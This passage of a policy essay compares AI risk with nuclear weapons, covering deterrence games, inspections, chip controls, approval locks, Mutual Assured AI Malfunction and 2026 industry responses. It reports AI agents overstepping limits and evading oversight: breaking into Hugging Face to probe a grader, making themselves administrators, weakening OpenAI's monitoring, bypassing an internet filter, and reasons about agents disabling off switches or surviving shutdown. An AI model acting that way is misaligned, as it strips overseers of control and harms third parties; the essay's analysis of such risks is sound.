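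Soares disagrees with the nuclear model about how the harm would happen, but he uses nuclear comparisons when he discusses the scale of the danger and policy. He calls superintelligence "more lethal than a nuclear exchange" and compares a country that builds it in defiance of a ban to a rogue state seeking the bomb.

### Deterring states

Nuclear deterrence works because each side has something to lose. The political scientist John Herz argued in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had broken through the territorial shell that once protected a state's people. Rivals could then restrain a nuclear power by threatening its cities. People who ask whether deterrence could work for AI often don't say whether they mean deterring a government from racing to build dangerous AI or deterring the AI itself, which are very different tasks.

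Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in his 2022 dissertation that nuclear weapons, climate catastrophe and AI have put states in a condition he called *survival interdependence*, in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, even if its leaders don't recognize this. Sears thought that treating such threats as ordinary questions of national security could make them worse. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with a rival will want to move faster, which increases the danger to both.

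Game theorists have simple models of such contests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither talked than if both did. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't, but if neither swerves, they crash.

The columnist Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Chicken fits the AI race better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into a stable pattern, as he thinks the superpowers did through deterrence, but he sees nothing stable about AI. He prefers Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, which, like Chicken, involves a threat that leaves something to chance. Kluth adds that in the AI version the matches have started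 to spark by themselves.

The game that fits depends on what each side believes about the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries each get 5 if both slow down and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If anyone loses control of AI, both get −1,000 instead.

| Chance of losing control | Your payoff if the rival slows | Your payoff if the rival races | Your best choice | Game |
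|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow 5, race 10 | Slow −10, race 0 | Race | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5%, but only if both race | Slow 5, race 10 | Slow −10, race −50 | Do the opposite of your rival | Chicken |
| 5% if anyone races | Slow 5, race −40.5 | Slow −59.5, race −50 | Do the same as your rival | Stag Hunt |

Kluth is right that a real chance of disaster changes the game. But a driver who swerves in Chicken is safe, whereas a country that slows down could still be destroyed by its rival's runaway AI. If Sears is right about survival interdependence, the race is closer to the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the other gets nothing. Kluth recommends that the United States and China start playing this game. Given these numbers, they would already be playing it if both believed that a single reckless developer could destroy them.

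In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any country that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. Their argument is plausible for a government that is sure its rivals will stop. But a government that expects its rivals to continue does better in the Stag Hunt by racing too, and one that thinks there is no danger is still in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

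Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a more direct form of deterrence, as Hatz explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each power would know that its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed if it tried to dominate them with superintelligence.

The two kinds of deterrence require different knowledge. To retaliate against a nuclear attack, a country only has to know that it has been attacked, but to sabotage a superintelligence project in time, it has to know how close the project is to succeeding. The Modern War Institute doubts that any country would know this. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. The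 arrival of superintelligence would produce no evidence as clear as this. A government might therefore strike a harmless project or wait too long.

AI could also weaken the deterrence that already exists. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether human-level AI would break the system that has kept the superpowers from total war. AI that can find hidden submarines would threaten that system, but the Modern War Institute expects AI to also help submarines hide, for example by running decoys.

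### Deterring agents

States can deter each other by threatening cities with nuclear weapons, but an AI agent has no cities to threaten. The obvious alternative is to threaten to shut it down, which deters the agent only if it expects to be caught and wants to keep running. An agent with copies on other machines may lose little when one copy is shut down. An agent that wants to keep running also has a reason to disable its off switch.

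The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of how such a threat can go wrong. The agents expected a grader to reject stolen answers, so they didn't submit any. In a sense, the grader had deterred them. But the threat of rejection also gave them a reason to break into Hugging Face, where METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about the grader.

Political scientists have studied a closer parallel, the control of armies by civilian governments. A government gives its army the means to overthrow it, because an army without those means couldn't defend the country. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* treats soldiers' obedience as depending partly on whether they expect to be caught and punished for disobeying. Dictators who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones and divide the command, which makes the army less threatening to them but worse at fighting. AI developers face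 a similar trade-off when they restrict an agent's tools. They may also have to keep working to control AI indefinitely, as governments do with their armies. This comparison is imperfect too, since officers, unlike AI systems, have salaries, families and reputations to lose.

Kluth sees a similar limit in his own metaphors, in which people make choices about a technology that is not itself a player. He thinks the metaphors fail once AI models become players, because AI has no built-in human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

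These problems with the comparison mainly undermine the hope that AI will turn out as well as nuclear weapons have. If deterrence helped to prevent a nuclear war, people can't count on the same protection against an agent that has nothing to lose. The problems don't refute the claim that people can lose control of AI agents.

### General-purpose, cheap to copy and privately developed

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Spies can often spot a country moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border, while anyone can download a released model and cheaply remove its safeguards by *fine-tuning* it (training it a little more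 on new data).

AI also has no division between civilian and military work comparable to the one in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, but an AI system that helps scientists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear division is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because the same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and France has extracted plutonium for civilian use for decades.

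These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear controls would work for AI, but not to think AI is less dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, say by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. With "easy nukes", small groups could have destroyed cities, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

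Suppose nine governments have nuclear weapons and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so within the year is about 0.09 percent. Now suppose a million people have an equally destructive weapon, and each is a hundred times less likely than a government to use it. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 63 percent.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. If 10,000 organizations ran AI agents, and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of losing control of them and causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be nearly 10 percent a year. A military with a few thousand warheads, by contrast, can keep track of where they all are.

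AI isn't an easy nuke today, because instructions for making a weapon don't supply the laboratory or the materials, and companies still keep their strongest models on their own computers. Cheap copies of models also help defenders, unlike spare warheads. Hugging Face, for example, used a freely available model to investigate the July attack. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology will make devastation that easy. But if AI does, its low barriers will make it worse than nuclear weapons, and the nuclear model will turn out to be an underestimate of the problem.

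### No Hiroshima

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to those bombings, and they list the absence of mass deaths among the ways AI differs. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that scientists don't agree that AI is an existential threat. They report that more than a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority, but far short of the agreement that followed Hiroshima.

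Everyone agreed in 1946 that the bomb was terrible, but people can overestimate what that agreement achieved, since the arms race went ahead anyway. That year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites research that concluded the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the same account, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other.

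The years before Hiroshima may be a better comparison for AI today. Several works Hatz reviews examine the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but not whether it would work. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research secret, with limited success. He later recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Experts disagreed about the danger then too, so if 1939 is the right year to compare, the lack of agreement about AI does not distinguish it from nuclear weapons.

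Disagreement isn't evidence that AI is dangerous either, since experts have disagreed about plenty of dangers that never appeared. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a legal duty to act without waiting for certainty, because a catastrophe might be irreversible. On the singularity model, waiting would be especially foolish, because humanity might not recover from the first disaster clear enough to convince everyone.

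### Hatz's defense of the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, and found more in their reference lists. Each work had to focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly to include the Cold War arms race. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for simply extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

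The works justify the comparison with a fairly consistent list of similarities. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs and could transform the world. Both have peaceful and harmful uses, matter a great deal to rival powers, and might cause harm on a global scale. The works are just as consistent about the differences, but Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful in three ways even without close similarity.

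The comparison with nuclear weapons can supply concepts and warnings. One group of researchers combined ideas about nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment, because secrecy won't keep their rivals far enough behind. The history of bold proposals like the Baruch Plan can also make people take equally bold ideas about AI seriously. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* makes a similar case, and presents the moral stigma around nuclear weapons as a model for discouraging dangerous AI.

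Hatz's answer to the critics is convincing as far as policy goes. Policymakers can learn from the differences between the technologies, for example that nuclear-style inspections would fail for software. But the comparison also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

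Premise 5 makes a stronger claim than Hatz defends. It treats nuclear weapons as a guide to how the danger arises, which works only if the causes are similar. An engineer can learn about one bridge from another that collapsed in the wind only if the first could sway in the same way. Hatz's selection can't settle whether the causes are similar, because she included only works with recommendations about AI. The differences she lists are mostly problems for policy, and their effects on the danger itself vary.

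| Difference | Problem for nuclear-style policy | Effect on how harm could arise |
|---|---|---|
| AI is software | Inspectors can't count copies as they count warheads | Copies could survive a shutdown |
| AI is advancing unusually fast | Institutions fall behind | People have less time to learn from small failures |
| Private companies lead | Treaties bind governments, not companies | Small, since companies and armies can both ignore warnings |
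| AI is hard to monitor | Countries can't easily check that others are complying | Operators may also miss what their own agents are doing |
| People disagree about the danger | Governments have less reason to accept limits | Indirect, since people may take fewer precautions |

These differences leave out an agent's ability to plan against its controllers, which matters more than any of them to how the harm could happen. The behavior of people does carry over from the nuclear case. Companies under pressure misread alarms, trust safeguards that have worked so far, and restart systems before they understand what went wrong. That supports a narrower version of premise 5, in which nuclear weapons are a guide to how organizations lose control but not to what an AI agent does next.

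### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will be like electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually and under human control. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. A company can release a better AI system within months, but hospitals, banks and courts take much longer to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

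This argument is against the singularity model's sudden break. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that turns directly into power, since people become more capable when they use AI as a tool. They argue against the nuclear model on the grounds that organizations won't trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, can then keep it under control. They accept that AI will cause accidents and that people will misuse it, but they expect society to manage these problems as it does with other technologies.

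Makrehchi, who sees AI partly as a continuation of earlier computing revolutions, suggests tests for whether it is still following the normal path. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether law, education and the job market can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, which is a step toward AI improving its own training without oversight, but people still supervise that work.

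In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, object that people adopt AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Many professionals began using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that people could control a much more capable AI whose goals differed from human goals. Reliable performance in minor jobs is weak evidence about such a system if it can tell when people are testing it.

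The incidents of 2026 show another weakness in the case for slow adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and they could do harm without any hospital or bank trusting them. Slow adoption protects people from systems that need approval before use, but not from systems that developers run on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that limited permissions and better isolation are normal engineering, and that OpenAI had neglected both.

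Narayanan and Kapoor have since written a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in the magazine *Asterisk*. The two groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon.

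## What each model recommends

People who expect AI accidents to recur for decades and people who expect a single transition to superintelligence should spend money on safety at different times. They can also hope to learn different amounts from failures. In practice, both groups borrow heavily from nuclear policy.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is the same every year, as it might be for nuclear arsenals. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent gives a chance of about 22 percent over 50 years, and halving the yearly risk lowers that chance to about 12 percent.

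On the singularity model, nearly all the danger might come at once. Suppose superintelligence arrives in ten years with a 22 percent chance of disaster, and the danger is over if humanity gets through the transition safely. A safeguard that halves the danger then has its full effect if people finish it before the transition, and none if they finish it later. The table shows the chance of catastrophe within 50 years.

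| When people halve the danger | Same risk every year | Single transition in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12% | 11% |
| After 5 years | 13% | 11% |
| After 15 years | 15% | 22% |
| Never | 22% | 22% |

A safeguard delayed by 15 years loses about a third of its value if the risk is constant, but all of its value if the risk comes from a single transition in year 10.

People can also learn more from failures when the risk is constant. If one failure in 100 became a catastrophe, a 0.5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would mean a failure about every two years, and people could use each one to improve their safeguards. Failures before a single transition are useful only if they have the same causes as the failure that would be catastrophic during it. If an AI behaved well until nobody could stop it, there would be no earlier failures of that kind to learn from.

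People who hold the nuclear weapons model have reason to fund safety work every year for as long as the technology exists, and to keep some money for emergencies. People who hold the singularity model should instead spend nearly all their safety money before the transition, either on making the first superintelligent system safe or on delaying it until someone knows how to make it safe.

Both sets of assumptions are too simple. Nobody knows when a transition would come. If it were equally likely to come in any of the next 50 years, the yearly chance of disaster would be about 0.44 percent, close to the constant risk. A safeguard finished after 15 years would still reduce the total risk to about 14 percent. The two models would then lead to similar advice, at least on timing.

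h may also change as AI becomes more capable. If it started at 0.5 percent and doubled every ten years, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years would be about 89 percent. If it instead fell by 5 percent a year, because safeguards improved faster than AI became dangerous, the total chance would stay below 10 percent however long people waited. A low but constant risk isn't good enough in the long run, since even 0.25 percent a year adds up to about 71 percent over 500 years.

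A fast enough rise in h, the yearly risk, looks a lot like a transition. If h doubles every year, each year adds more risk than all the earlier years together. People could still learn from early failures but would have very little time to use the lessons.

### Inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Altman and others have proposed an IAEA for AI, which might require developers to declare their data centers and largest training runs. Inspectors would then count the chips, check the power supply and test the finished models.

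Nuclear inspectors can rely on physics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty covered the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they emitted. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector who counts chips learns how large a model somebody could train, but not what the model will do. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods can yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

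One work that Hatz reviews is more hopeful. It argues that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements, provided that inspectors focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods in advance.

Secrecy is another obstacle. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that inspectors who came to count chips might learn other secrets. With current techniques, monitoring what the chips are doing would probably be too intrusive for rival countries to accept. The paper suggests testing methods on a small scale first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988, when a joint experiment showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

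Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons watch *breakout time*, the minimum time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for AI might be the time between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. Inspectors who visit every three months would have several chances to raise the alarm if this transition took two years, but would probably miss it if it took two weeks. Regular inspections therefore suit the nuclear model well, but on the singularity model they work only if the transition is slow.

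Within a country, regulators could go further and make developers prove their systems are safe. Nuclear regulators already require operators to show that they keep certain risks below set limits, and some of the works Hatz reviews propose the same "affirmative safety" for AI. A nuclear plant's operator can calculate much of the risk from how often pumps and valves fail. An AI developer has to rely mainly on tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

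Hatz's review also suggests that developers should decide in advance which events they must report. This would take little effort, and the list should include events like the alarm that OpenAI's staff looked into on June 27.

### Controlling chips like uranium

Hardware is the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Enriching uranium takes a large and expensive plant, and training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can detect such a data center, measure its computing power and deny chips to particular buyers. They can't easily do any of this with data or algorithms. The supply chain for AI chips is also very concentrated. Some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

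A government could give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to the data center, much as inspectors track uranium. It could also require cloud companies to report very large training runs. A more ambitious idea is to design the hardware so that a risky training run can't start until several parties approve it.

Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record encouraging, since there has never been an act of nuclear terrorism, but they acknowledge the analogy's limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards would have more trouble finding smuggled ones. A chip also corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it does the processing instead of being the material. The most serious difference is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, whereas someone who learns how a bomb works still needs the material to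 build one.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If regulators control training runs above 10^26 operations, and developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, then after two years a developer could reach that ability with a ninth of the controlled amount. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. They expect chip controls to delay dangerous abilities rather than prevent them, and want society to use the time to build defenses.

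On the nuclear model, chip controls limit how many organizations can build the most powerful systems, but they don't make those organizations careful. Nobody disputed OpenAI's right to the chips that ran the agents in July. On the singularity model, a delay before the transition could be extremely valuable. But chip controls would not provide that delay if better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because a company could then start one with the chips it already had.

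### Human approval for dangerous acts

Some nuclear weapons have locks called Permissive Action Links, which keep anyone from arming the weapon without a code from higher command. A version for AI would let an agent read files and draft changes freely, but a separate system would stop it from deleting backups, spending large sums or switching off a monitor without a person's approval.

This is probably the nuclear measure that would help most with failures like those of 2026. In October, agents at OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring, and a lock of this kind would have required a person to approve the change first. But an agent, unlike a warhead, can try to get past its lock. The agents in July repeatedly made themselves administrators, and an administrator can often change the rules about who has to approve what, so the lock has to run somewhere the agent can't access.

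Approval also takes time. If a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the reviewer works for five and a half hours and barely reads any of them. An agent could still do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Locks work best when the list of dangerous acts is short, as it is for a missile, and are much harder to design for an agent whose ordinary work includes changing software.

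Countries could help one another build such locks, but nuclear history suggests this is difficult. Hatz reviews a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people, rather than AI, in charge of launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a nuclear launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker countries that are losing ground.

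Under the singularity model, the most important approval comes before a company lets AI systems design their successors without supervision. After that, people might be approving work they can no longer understand.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines the two models. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.) It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The proposal starts from a premise of the singularity model, an *intelligence recursion* in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The paper warns that one country could quickly gain an overwhelming lead this way. That country might then be able to disarm its rivals, or it might lose control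 of its AI and endanger everyone. In both cases, other countries would have a strong reason to stop it.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers.

Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

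Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective, and argue that AI lacks some of them and may lack the rest. For example, everyone recognizes a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies a military response. A country might hide its project, or rebuild it elsewhere after an attack. Sabotage could also provoke a far worse reply. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China's leaders might prefer to accept American dominance rather than risk sabotage.

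Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, reply that these critics wrongly assume MAIM depends on retaliation. They argue that sabotage can deter a country even if nobody can prove who would be responsible. Their red line is fully autonomous AI research, and they say red lines can be somewhat vague, as they are for cyberattacks on power grids. They also argue that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that in most projections months or years pass between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

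This is a good answer on retaliation and attribution, but a government could still strike too early or too late, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also warns. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of attempting a recursion each year. Spies would detect 80 percent of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. About three-quarters of alarms would then be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

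Real spies would have an even harder job, because companies already let AI do a large share of their research. From outside, a data center where people supervise that work might look just like one where nobody does. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want countries to agree on ways to monitor one another and to start with milder forms of sabotage. That would help, though it requires some cooperation between rivals who are threatening each other.

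It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect that no country would press on at all costs. But if MAIM only slows a determined country down, it delays the transition without preventing it.

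The hardest problem may be that MAIM requires countries to leave their AI projects vulnerable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. So Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But on the nuclear model, poor security is one of the main ways to lose control of AI. A company would have to stop criminals from breaking in and its own AI agents from escaping, while still leaving foreign governments a way to shut its project down.

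### Surviving accidents and rivals

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks and accidents less damaging than threaten anyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach, inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War. Submarines that could survive a surprise attack, for instance, gave leaders less reason to launch in a hurry. A country that expected to withstand a rival's lead in AI would likewise have less reason to race or strike first.

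In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to competition between countries. He describes AI as a marathon as well as a sprint, and scores each country by what it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that developed advanced AI more slowly could still come out ahead if it recovered better from accidents. According to RAND's key findings, resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems.

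If the nuclear model is right, building resilience is excellent advice. Backups, manual controls and spare equipment help after an AI accident, and also after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. They help much less if the singularity model is right, because nobody can recover from a superintelligence that has permanently taken control. Even then, resilience might reduce the fear of falling behind, which is one of the main reasons for an AI race.

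### What companies and governments did in 2026

The training pauses of 2026 fit the nuclear model better than the singularity model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

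In September an agent got past an internet filter during training at OpenAI. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company then announced a much broader pause, which covered other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

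An operator does much the same after an accident at a nuclear plant, shutting down the reactor and repairing the fault before restarting it. This works only if the repair also prevents the next failure, and OpenAI's repairs in early July didn't. Under the singularity model, a pause of a few weeks achieves little unless researchers use the time to learn how to control much more capable AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relied more directly on the singularity model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario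 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

Amodei's proposals also draw on both models, since the evaluators would resemble the inspectors whom American regulators station at nuclear plants. The evaluators could report that AI was taking over a company's research, but they wouldn't slow it down. Coordinating the pace of development could slow it down, but no company can do that alone. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

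Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with other countries, instead of racing to superintelligence. They argue that a race could lead to a rival's victory, a war, or humanity losing control to an AI more intelligent than people. Earlier arms races carried only the first two dangers. They also think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it to start. They quote President Trump's opposing view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

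On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name comes from the singularity model, but its measures are ways to supervise fallible organizations: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A good auditor could find out whether a company follows up on alarms, which might prevent another attack like the one in July, but audits alone wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

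Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel has a nuclear precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

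Fujimoto and Benz would count the channel as a *confidence-building measure*, which reduces risk through openness rather than limits on weapons. They think countries can start with such measures but may not be ready for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Nuclear arms control is itself weak, because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

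If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese networks by accident, a quick message could keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the company would first have to notice the break-in and tell its own government. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare portal.
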